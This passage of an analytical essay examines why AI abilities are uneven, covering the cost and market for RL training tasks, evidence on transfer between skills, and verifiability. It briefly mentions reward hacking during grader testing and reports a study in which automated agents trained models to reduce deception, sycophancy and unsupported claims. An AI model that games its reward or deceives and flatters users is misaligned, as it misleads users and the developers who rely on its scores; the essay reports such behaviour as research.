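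These examples show how much one improvement can make possible, but Mollick picked them after the improvement had happened. Attention from developers also doesn't guarantee a fix. Mollick says that many companies are working on the lack of long-term memory, and that it may prove harder to fix than they expect.

Some bottlenecks lie outside the model. Mollick describes a project in which GPT-4.1, with suitable prompts and software, redid twelve large reviews of medical research in two days, work that would normally take one person about twelve years. The model could not open supplementary files or email the original researchers for unpublished data. Those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to deal with them. A developer could fix this by giving the model access to files and email. The developer could do much less to speed up a clinical trial, which has to wait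 for real patients however quickly a model proposes new drugs.

### How a targeted repair works

A repair begins when somebody notices a failure and describes it precisely enough to reproduce. In early 2026, Barber and Denain conducted interviews for the research institute Epoch AI with 18 people who build or buy training tasks. Several valued experience using the models over research skills. One thought a very heavy user of a coding product might know better than an AI researcher where the models currently fail.

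The developer then needs a test set that represents the failure and stays out of training, since a model could otherwise improve on those exact questions and nothing else. If the complaint is that a model makes ugly, confusing slides, the test set might contain several hundred requests for slide decks, with different subjects, audiences and source documents.

The developer next needs training tasks and a way to grade them. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* uses slides as an example of how developers buy both. The developer asks a data vendor for a working copy of PowerPoint in which the model can practise. The vendor also hires consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, so that another model can score each deck.

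Other office work needs more preparation. In a 2026 talk published by Sequoia Capital, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, describes a legal environment. Lawyers from large firms outline a case based on a real project, including the messages and files that would have accompanied it. Models help write those documents, and the vendor loads them into copies of Google's office programs. A task might be to find one company's maximum liability under a particular law, with the relevant facts spread across the files.

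Programming tasks are easier to supply because software projects already contain problems, solutions and tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated process that began with 450,000 code changes from public projects. It kept a change only if at least one test failed beforehand and the change fixed every failing test without breaking any that had passed. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes.

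The grader also needs testing. Mercor has a model attempt a task ten times, scores the attempts, and has reviewers and software check whether the scores match the quality of the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees said this takes many rounds, partly because of reward hacking.

After that, the developer adjusts the difficulty. Common RL methods depend on differences between attempts at the same task, so training has no effect if all the attempts fail or all succeed. Interviewees wanted a pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is 6%, so most of the computing time does not improve the model. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

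This makes RL better at turning an unreliable ability into a reliable one than at creating an ability from scratch. When a model never succeeds, the developer can write easier tasks or first train it to imitate good examples. Imitation needs only one good solution per task, so it is also useful when solutions are easy to produce but hard to grade.

The developer then trains the model and runs the held-out test set along with tests of unrelated abilities. The unrelated tests are needed because training changes the whole network, so a model that improves at making slides could get worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. If an important ability has declined, the developer changes the mix of training tasks and tries again.

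Foody reports that in one such project, Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 professional tasks using about $500,000 of compute. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, and it also improved on tests that did not use Mercor's simulated files. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and Foody doesn't say whether any other abilities declined. The model still failed nearly three-quarters of the legal tasks after the training. A buyer would still have to check everything, so even a large improvement like this may not yet bring in much revenue.

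### The market for training tasks

Developers now buy a large share of this work. Mathematics and programming came first because answers in both are easy to check. By early 2026, Barber and Denain heard that demand was growing significantly for routine office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. One founder said that laboratories look for work that is both valuable and measurable. Interest in mathematics may have been shrinking, and one reason Barber and Denain heard was that training on it carries over less well to other abilities.

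Kourabi and Patel attribute models' better handling of Excel and PowerPoint to additional RL on such tasks, as one would expect if developers fix the weaknesses that cost them revenue. They also report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, at about $20,000 each, to train an agent that uses a browser. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million, and the company can reuse them to train later models.

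Barber and Denain's interviewees gave prices for several parts of the work:

- **A single task** usually cost $200 to $2,000, and rarely as much as $20,000.
- **An environment** could cost around $300,000 if it was a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, far more than the $20,000 that Kourabi and Patel report for a simple copy of a website.
- **A contract** often came to six or seven figures per quarter.
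- **Exclusive rights** made a deal four to five times as expensive.

Money was not the main constraint. The interviewees said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. For example, contractors may hand in tasks written by a chatbot. One laboratory researcher complained that many website copies were too buggy to be useful. A founder said their company's revenue was limited by how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality.

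Prices for the hardest work have since risen. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, reported in July that leading laboratories would pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task. Models had become so capable that it was hard to write a task they usually failed. Mechanize, a vendor, expected one good task a week from engineers earning at least $400,000 a year, or roughly $8,000 of salary per task.

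Making tasks difficult can also make them unrealistic. Kan and colleagues point to a test in which a model must plan an itinerary from a prompt of more than 1,000 words. In real life, most of the work would be collecting those details from emails, messages and websites. A model could get better at the test without helping the customer much. One remedy is to record people at work, and Meta has begun to track its employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements. It has also assigned about 3,000 engineers to make training tasks full time.

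Estimates of total spending vary widely. According to a press report that Barber and Denain cite, Anthropic had by September 2025 discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investment firm's analysis, puts Anthropic's annual spending on contracts signed in 2025 at only tens of millions of dollars. 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a July 2026 discussion among industry analysts, gives the leading laboratories a combined budget of well over $10 billion for that year. Sean Cai, in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), puts data spending at $10–15 billion a year for each laboratory but does not make clear what the figure includes.

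Vendors' revenue provides a partial check. Kan and colleagues estimate that the three largest, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each take in more than $1 billion a year, and several newer firms around $100 million. Mercor's annualized revenue had reached about $2 billion by the time of Foody's talk. These revenues support an estimate of several billion dollars for the market. A figure above $10 billion for every laboratory seems too high unless it also includes large costs beyond purchases from these vendors, such as the laboratories' own staff.

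### What one repair costs and when it pays

The prices from early 2026 allow a rough estimate of the cost of a repair with 1,000 tasks and one environment. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute per task in RL training. The totals below are calculated from these figures and are not a reported budget.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
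| 1,000 tasks at $200–2,000 | $0.20 million | $2.00 million |
| One environment at $20,000–300,000 | $0.02 million | $0.30 million |
| Compute at $2,400 per task | $2.40 million | $2.40 million |
| Total | $2.62 million | $4.70 million |

Compute accounts for more than half the total in both cases. This gives developers a reason to buy good tasks, since a faulty $200 task can waste $2,400 of compute. But the compute figure is uncertain. Mercor's project used only about $280 of compute per task, perhaps because it trained a smaller model. Coding tasks at $5,000 each, however, would raise the high estimate to $7.7 million, and exclusive rights could raise it further. The table leaves out the cost of the developer's own staff and any failed attempts.

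These are small sums for a leading developer. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $4.5 million an hour, roughly the high estimate for one repair.

A developer that wants to maximise profit should pay for a repair if:

chance of success × extra gross profit > data + compute + staff + profit lost by postponing other work

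Extra gross profit includes the profit on sales that the developer would otherwise lose to a competitor. Suppose a repair costs $4.7 million and is certain to work. The analysts in 许's account put the gross margin on sales to software developers and businesses, who pay by use, at 85% or more. At 85%, the repair would need to bring in or protect about $5.5 million of revenue to cover its cost. That is roughly 0.1% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* gives as $4.6 billion. If the repair had only an even chance of working, a successful repair would need to bring in or protect about $11 million.

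The last term in the condition, the opportunity cost, can determine whether a repair is made. If two repairs each cost $4.7 million, and one is worth $8 million in gross profit and the other $40 million, both are profitable. But a developer with only one team that can check the tasks properly has to postpone the less valuable one, and may keep postponing it as more valuable repairs appear. According to the same analysts, programming provides more than 70% of the revenue that leading laboratories earn from pay-per-use access to their models. A modest improvement in programming can therefore be worth more than removing a severe weakness in a small field.

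A vendor that has built an environment can sell it again at almost no extra cost. ChinaTalk estimates that American vendors sell about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese laboratories, some of which have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer may therefore keep its advantage only briefly, which lowers the return on repairing a weakness first. But its rivals can then repair the same weakness more cheaply, and each has a reason to do so once customers can compare products.

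A practice environment also loses value as models improve. ChinaTalk notes that a developer who waits long enough could ask a newer model, such as GPT-6 Astra, to produce good slides for training, or even to build the environment. Waiting makes sense when a weakness costs the developer little in the meantime, but it is more expensive when the weakness loses customers every month.

### Using AI systems to carry out repairs

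If AI systems could do much of this work themselves, more repairs would be worth paying for. The best evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The study targeted ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and making claims that a source doesn't support. These are problems of behaviour more than of skill, but repairing them involves most of the same steps as repairing a gap in skill.

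For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared what they had learned. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

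Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. A model that starts at 40% and reaches 85%, for example, has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%. They averaged these results across benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing only the easiest version of a problem.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Improvements from training against a single benchmark did not carry over in this way, so even automated repair needs a varied test set.

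Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that the study paid human researchers. At $4 an hour, five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960. A full repair would cost far more, because this figure excludes the graphics processors, the agents that surveyed earlier research, and the human work of choosing and checking the benchmarks.

The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had addressed. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six researchers closed an average of 20%. The conditions favoured the agents, which could revise their methods after seeing results and were scored on the best of about 150 attempts. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it. The study shows that cheap, repeated trial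 and error works well here, but not that the agents have better ideas than people.

Side effects are a bigger concern for anyone planning to sell the repaired model. The study rejected methods that clearly harmed general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but its tests were small and could miss any drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops might have been chance, but drops in all ten cases suggest that the repairs made the models worse at following instructions, so a business customer might well prefer the unrepaired model.

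Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not gone through most of its safety training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, gave the early version a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is closer to what a developer would need, but it is a single trial, and the score came from the same kind of automated audit whose scores Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise.

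Before this study, in March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced several safety failures with little human help. Both projects worked on failures people had already identified. Chen and colleagues also excluded benchmarks on which the original model scored below 5%, because such a low score might mean that it lacked an ability altogether. Their results are therefore good evidence that repairing known, measurable behaviour is getting cheaper, but little evidence about the cost of supplying a missing skill. The study also did not test whether the repairs survive later training on other tasks.

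### Weaknesses that the argument does not cover

The economic case holds only when a developer can see a weakness, check whether a fix worked, and earn or protect revenue by fixing it. Many weaknesses don't meet all three conditions. If a model makes a plausible error in a report that nobody checks, the harm falls on the customer, who doesn't know about the error and so has no reason to complain or cancel.

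Checking a model's work can also be too expensive. In biology, an experiment can show whether a model's proposal was right, but Kourabi and Patel note that a single experiment may cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for almost nothing.

Even common and valuable work can be missing from the tests. Foody asks people what share of their tasks involves dealing with others, and most say 60% or 70%. His rough estimate is that only 1% of evaluations measure how well models do this. He expects vendors to fill the gap with simulated colleagues, but those will need graders that can tell good cooperation from bad.

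Other weaknesses are easy to see and check, but repairing them would bring in too little money. If a repair costs $4.7 million and would add $1 million of revenue in total, no profit-seeking developer will pay for it. If the same repair cost a tenth as much, it would be worth making at an 85% margin on the added revenue, provided that the developer had no better use for its staff. Cheaper methods can therefore make repairs profitable in smaller markets, although somebody still has to build the tests for each market.

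## The case that general progress closes gaps without targeted work

Repairing weaknesses one at a time requires somebody to find each one, build tests for it and pay for the training. Some people who expect AI's gaps to close think most of this work will be unnecessary. They believe larger models and better training methods raise nearly all abilities together, so even a model's worst skills will eventually be better than a person's.

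### Rising abilities and a fixed human level

In One Useful Thing, Mollick discusses a widely shared picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo that makes this case. Human ability hardly changes from year to year, while AI ability grows quickly. AI may always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but that matters little once it runs the machine better than any person.

Suppose, for example, that people score 100 at both programming and shopkeeping, on a scale with no upper limit, and a model scores 200 at programming and 40 at shopkeeping. If both of the model's scores double twice, they reach 800 and 160. Its programming score is still five times its shopkeeping score, but it now beats people at both.

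Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a similar conclusion in his essay *Situational Awareness*. His chart, which Toner reproduces, shows computing power rising over time and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler. The line continues straight up to an automated AI researcher. Toner calls this the clearest example of someone expecting jaggedness to go away.

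School ages describe these systems poorly. Toner thinks her three-year-old could probably learn within a year to count the crossing lines that confused models capable of doctoral-level science. Capability is also hard to plot on a vertical scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. Combined indexes have the same problem because the size of each step depends on the index's assumptions, so a trend that is straight on one scale can bend on another.

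Pueyo's picture also depends on every ability continuing to grow. Mollick's main counterexample is long-term memory. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, and doubling a score of zero leaves it at zero. In some kinds of work, the level to beat is also not fixed. Toner notes that hackers and military opponents try to make a system fail. If they use AI too, the standard rises as the model improves.

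Where abilities do grow, the question is whether they grow together. That depends on how far transfer reaches from trained tasks to untrained ones.

### One common dimension in benchmark scores

People who expect broad transfer can point out that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on many benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

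Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and Charles Spearman developed factor analysis to study it. The method separates what many tests have in common from what is specific to each. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a question, while stressing that the analogy with people is only mathematical. A close relative called principal component analysis is easier to follow step by step:

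1. Make a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark dominates merely because its scores are more spread out.
3. Give each benchmark a weight and add up every model's weighted scores, which produces one number per model. A computer looks for the weights that spread these numbers out the most. The result is the first component.
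4. Divide the variance of those numbers by the total variance in the table. This is the first component's share.
5. Subtract what the first component explains, and repeat the search on what is left.

If *k* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share is:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

The first principal component explains 10% of the variance in models' standardized scores on ten benchmarks if the benchmarks are uncorrelated, and about 76% if every pair has a correlation of 0.73. In the second case, one number per model is enough to reproduce most of the variation in the table of scores.

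Early studies of language models found different numbers of dimensions in their abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. One found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and the other found only one. The blog argues that factor analysis needs tests covering nearly every relevant ability, which psychologists took decades to assemble and AI researchers still lack. Work in 2024 on "observational scaling laws" used a few shared dimensions, estimated from models already released, to predict how other models would perform.

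In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed results from the 39 benchmarks in the institute's capabilities index. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to tests as different as graduate science and computer-aided design. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness", and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

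*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a later analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, found a larger common factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The difference from Epoch's figure may not be very informative about AI, since the two analyses used different models, tests and statistical methods.

Even a share of 75% leaves room for serious weaknesses. In the 2026 analysis, each benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.76 with the common factor. Squaring 0.76 gives 0.58, so up to 42% of the variation on a single benchmark could be unrelated to the factor. The ten benchmarks were standard measures of AI ability, so a skill that nobody tests could be far behind without affecting the result.

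### Why correlated scores do not prove transfer

A developer could have one team for mathematics and another for slide decks, with neither team's training improving the other skill. If every new model scores 10 points higher on both, the two scores will correlate perfectly and one component will explain all of the variance, even though there was no transfer between the skills.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Gaps could close in either world, but in the contingent one developers have to work on each ability separately, and any skill they ignore stays weak.

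Epoch treats the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The heavy spending on specialised training tasks is also evidence for it, although developers might buy such tasks even if training on each one improved performance on many others.

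The wide range of release dates also strengthens the correlations. Epoch's data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Rankings are more likely to differ from test to test among models released within a few months of one another, which are the models buyers choose between.

Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A system could therefore acquire many skills one by one without becoming general in this sense.

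### Training on one subject and testing on others

An experiment can test whether gains transfer between subjects by training a model on one subject and measuring its performance on others. The strongest evidence for transfer comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had been pretrained but not tuned, on mathematics alone. One version learned by RL, with a reward for correct final answers, and the other learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model.

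| Test | Before (%) | RL on mathematics (%) | Imitation on mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

RL on mathematics raised the programming score by 10.9 points and the science score by 15.1. Imitation produced nearly the same gain in mathematics but made the model much worse at following instructions, so the effect on other skills depends on the training method as well as the subject. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that RL on mathematics preserved other skills better than imitation did, but that gains outside mathematics were limited.

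A model fresh from pretraining may do badly on a test partly because it has not yet learned to answer questions properly, and almost any training could help with that. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, started instead from a small model that already reasoned step by step. They trained three copies on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects that rely on specialist knowledge. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points on average elsewhere. Training on mathematics improved programming, but training on either one did not improve results on the legal, medical and financial tests as a group. When they repeated the mathematics training on a different model, the average for other subjects rose by 1.4 points, so the effect depends partly on the starting model.

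Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with their versions before RL training. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the subjects the developers had trained and fell by 3.2 points in the rest. Results varied widely between models. One model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other subjects, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points in both. Across the model families they compared, greater size increased the gains in trained subjects more than the gains in other subjects, although this pair, on its own, would suggest that scale improves transfer.

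#### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* that training a model on one subject can improve its performance on others, depending on how much of those subjects it saw in pretraining. They trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six subjects at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but they improved substantially at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and reading tables only when trained on examples of the same task.

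The results on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house, were especially uneven. A 7-billion-parameter model whose training included such puzzles scored 39.4%, while three models of the same size trained mainly on mathematics and science scored 1% or less. The test gives partial credit, so scores that close to zero suggest that part of the models' trouble was presenting an answer at all. Training on other subjects also helped much more with easy programming tests than with hard ones.

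If RL mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining, it should bring broad gains in mathematics and programming, because the internet is full of both. It should help less with a skill that hardly appears in the training text.

#### Open-ended conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared automatic checks with a reward model, a grader trained to predict which answers people prefer. They gave each copy of a 4-billion-parameter model 5,000 prompts. RL on mathematics with automatic checks raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, though very few of the prompts involved programming. Most of the mathematics gain came from better reasoning rather than tidier answers, which makes it less likely that this kind of transfer is only a matter of format.

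In open-ended conversation, the mathematics-trained copy won 29.9% of comparisons with a reference model, up from 4.3% before training. A copy trained on ordinary chat requests with the reward model won 61.2%. More automatically checked training didn't close the gap, as another model trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects won only 30.3%. The chat-trained copy also came within a point of the mathematics-trained one on HumanEval and MATH500.

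In this experiment, transfer from chat to mathematics was much stronger than transfer from mathematics to chat. An AI judge scored the conversations, so the scores measure what such a judge prefers and only indirectly what users need. Even so, the result is some evidence against expecting more training in mathematics and programming to produce good conversation without further work.

#### Agents in new surroundings

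The evidence for transfer is weakest for tasks that require a model to act over many steps, which include many of the jobs companies want to automate. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five settings: a web shop, a search task, a crafting game, a simulated household or a grid world. Scores in the training setting rose by between 15 and 79 points, while the average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. One agent trained in the grid world fell from 28.6% to 10.3% in the web shop.

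Agents trained on easy tasks did much better on harder tasks in the same setting. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised one agent's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Agents could also learn several settings in turn and forget little, which is encouraging for targeted repair. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) examined which training settings transfer best and found that transfer depended on how much information the agent receives about its surroundings and how much planning the tasks require.

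This may explain why a founder who sells training tasks told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others. However, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated the minimum accuracy that training in mathematics, programming, database queries or general reasoning could guarantee in other subjects, and mathematics training gave the best guarantees. But none of those subjects resembles updating a customer record in unfamiliar software, which is closer to what the founder's customers now want. The founder also has a commercial reason to prefer tasks that need a purpose-built environment.

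All of these experiments used small open models, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and far less training than a commercial model receives. Leading developers train on a much wider mixture of tasks, and skills might transfer better from hundreds of settings than from one. No public experiment has tested this at the scale of the largest models.

### What chess shows about added data

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a model improved through transfer or because its developer added data. For example, Karpathy credits GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to added chess games, not to scale. According to *Jagged Intelligence*, a page of notes on his views, he concluded that "we are slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing".

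OpenAI has confirmed part of Karpathy's account. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper the company published in December 2023, states in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written out as lists of moves, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had therefore selected chess games for quality. The passage does not give the number of games or compare GPT-4's data with GPT-3.5's, so it supports Karpathy's account but does not prove it.

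Later results don't show chess skill rising steadily with scale or over time. In experiments that Willison describes, the newer GPT-4o needed example moves and careful prompting to play almost as well as one version of GPT-3.5. In early 2026, the newsletter Signal to Noise reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 12% of a set of chess puzzles from Epoch AI, while a Claude Opus model tested about five months later solved 10%. GPT-5.2 solved 49%.

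A difference of two points could be chance, but five months of progress in Claude models had clearly not made them much better at chess. The newsletter concludes that a developer's choice of subjects for later training matters a great deal. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies knows whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on chess or whether its general reasoning was better suited to the puzzles.

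### The cost of training one skill on a fixed budget

If transfer is limited, effort spent on one skill may come at the expense of others. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Training changes a model in many small steps, and the combined size of those steps is the budget, B. At each step, every skill receives a share of the effort, depending on how strongly the step affects it. Adding up one skill's shares over the whole of training gives its total, W. The totals for all the skills must add up to the budget:

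W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ = B

Under the paper's assumptions, a skill that receives W units of the budget improves by at least α × W, apart from a small error, where α is a fixed number. Suppose the budget is 100, α is 0.1, and programming, planning and conversation receive 50, 30 and 20. Ignoring the error, their guaranteed gains are 5, 3 and 2 points. If the developer raises programming to 70 and cuts planning to 20 and conversation to 10, the guaranteed gains become 7, 2 and 1.

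Only the guaranteed minimum has to fall, and actual gains may be higher. The theorem also caps the sum of all gains at β × B. If β were 0.5 in this example, the three skills could gain up to 50 points between them, although the theorem guarantees only 10. How close they come to the cap depends on how much each training step helps several skills at once.

Shu and Wei describe this sharing with a coupling coefficient that runs from −1 to 1. It measures how closely the changes that improve one skill align with those that improve another. If two skills are equally sensitive to training and their coupling is 0.5, a small change that adds 1 point to programming adds about half a point to the other skill. With a coupling of −0.2, the other skill loses 0.2 points.

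The theorem shows what follows once the couplings are known, but the paper does not measure them, so it does not settle whether transfer is broad. One result from Yin and colleagues gives a rough idea, because they kept the number of prompts fixed. When they replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts, under the same reward model, the MATH500 score fell only from 78.8% to 78.6%. The model scored 54.0% on conversation, noticeably below the 61.2% scored by the copy trained only on chat.

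The computing budget is also growing, and a developer with four times the computing power can divide it among skills as unevenly as before and still improve every one. Shu and Wei predict that scaling up a narrow training objective will raise performance broadly but leave the profile uneven. Pueyo could accept that prediction, since his argument requires only that the weak skills pass the human level.

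### Whether automated research would fill the remaining gaps

Some people expect AI systems to take over AI research and then repair whatever is still weak. Toner calls this a "canonical anti-jagged view" and says it may be right. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, projects that fully automated programming would lead within about a year to systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

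Reed (2026) replies in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated researchers would face the same uneven training signals as human ones. Reed starts from the claim that a model becomes good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because its written record, the code, is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. There are many books about winning elections and negotiating deals, but very few complete records of the steps someone took and what resulted.

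Reed considers several ways in which an isolated group of AI researchers might get around this:

- **Learning from fewer examples** would help where some data exist. Where there are none, Reed argues, even a huge improvement in efficiency achieves nothing.
- **Simulated practice** requires someone to know what success looks like. Reed cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on one benchmark. And some information, such as what customers will pay for a new product, does not exist until somebody offers it to them.
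- **Learning on the job** would let a system pick up missing skills after its release. But Reed doubts that researchers could choose the best method for this without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

Reed concludes that advanced abilities outside programming will arrive as companies use AI across the economy, rather than suddenly from a data centre, but calls parts of the argument a guess.

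A reader's comment on the essay disputes how much of an obstacle this is. Neural networks sometimes do poorly on new examples for a long time and then improve suddenly, which is called grokking. If general ability can jump this way, a limited amount of varied data might be enough. The commenter adds that companies can deploy AI first in industries where that is easy and use what they learn to train better models. Grokking is best known from small, artificial tasks, so it is weak evidence about running a business. The deployment point is stronger, because Reed's argument applies fully only to a laboratory with no outside contact. Real developers have customers, buy tasks from lawyers and engineers, and can hire people to demonstrate a job.

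Learning on the job also seems a better answer than Reed allows. People become competent in a new job within weeks or months, without a large set of solved examples. A system that could do the same would still need access to the workplace, as Reed says, but it would need far less time and data to learn each new kind of work. The remaining disagreement is about how much practice such a system would need, and whether its first design could be good enough without broad testing.

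The experiment in which Claude agents repaired ten kinds of unwanted behaviour partly supports both positions. The agents found effective training methods quickly and cheaply, but people had chosen the failures and supplied the benchmarks. To fill gaps on their own, automated researchers would also have to notice weaknesses that no existing test covers and build tests that experienced practitioners would accept.

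## The case that weaknesses last where success is hard to check

Reed's claim that a model becomes good at what it can practise resembles an earlier argument in Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025). Karpathy writes that in the 1980s, the jobs most exposed to computers were those that a programmer could describe as exact rules, such as typing and bookkeeping. Training a neural network does not require such rules, because developers choose an objective and training searches for a network that meets it. Karpathy concludes that the best guide to what AI will automate is whether a computer can check the result.

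### What a model can practise

Karpathy says a model can practise a task only if it can restart from the same point, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt scored automatically. Programming meets all three conditions, since software can restore the code to its earlier state, run hundreds of attempts in parallel and test each one. Other work can fail any of them. A salary negotiation can't restart, because the other side remembers the first offer. Each attempt at a clinical trial takes years. A model can write a thousand wedding speeches in an afternoon, but no program can reliably predict which one the guests would enjoy.

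Karpathy expects AI systems to improve fast at tasks that meet the conditions, possibly surpassing the best experts. He thinks skill at other tasks has to come from transfer or from imitating examples, which he considers a weaker method. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense. The experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this view, since RL on mathematics improved their model's conversation much less than training on conversation did.

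But the conditions do not explain Karpathy's own best-known example. A program can grade answers to the car-wash question by looking for one word, and each attempt takes almost no compute. If ease of checking were all that mattered, models should have answered it correctly long before they could rework large code bases.

### Revenue as a second condition

In an April 2026 post on X, Karpathy (2026) added that revenue and market size determine what the leading laboratories include in RL training. That would explain the car-wash question, because no customer pays for the answer. He also wrote that he was still not fully satisfied with his explanation.

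Earlier that month he had used both conditions to explain why OpenAI's coding product could restructure an entire code base while its voice mode struggled with simple questions. Code comes with tests, and businesses pay well for it, so the largest share of the staff works on it. But Willison (2026), who quotes the post, notes that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. The contrast is therefore better evidence for the effect of money than for the effect of easy checking, because OpenAI had kept only the coding product up to date.

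Combining the two conditions gives four cases:

| Case | Example | What the argument implies |
|---|---|---|
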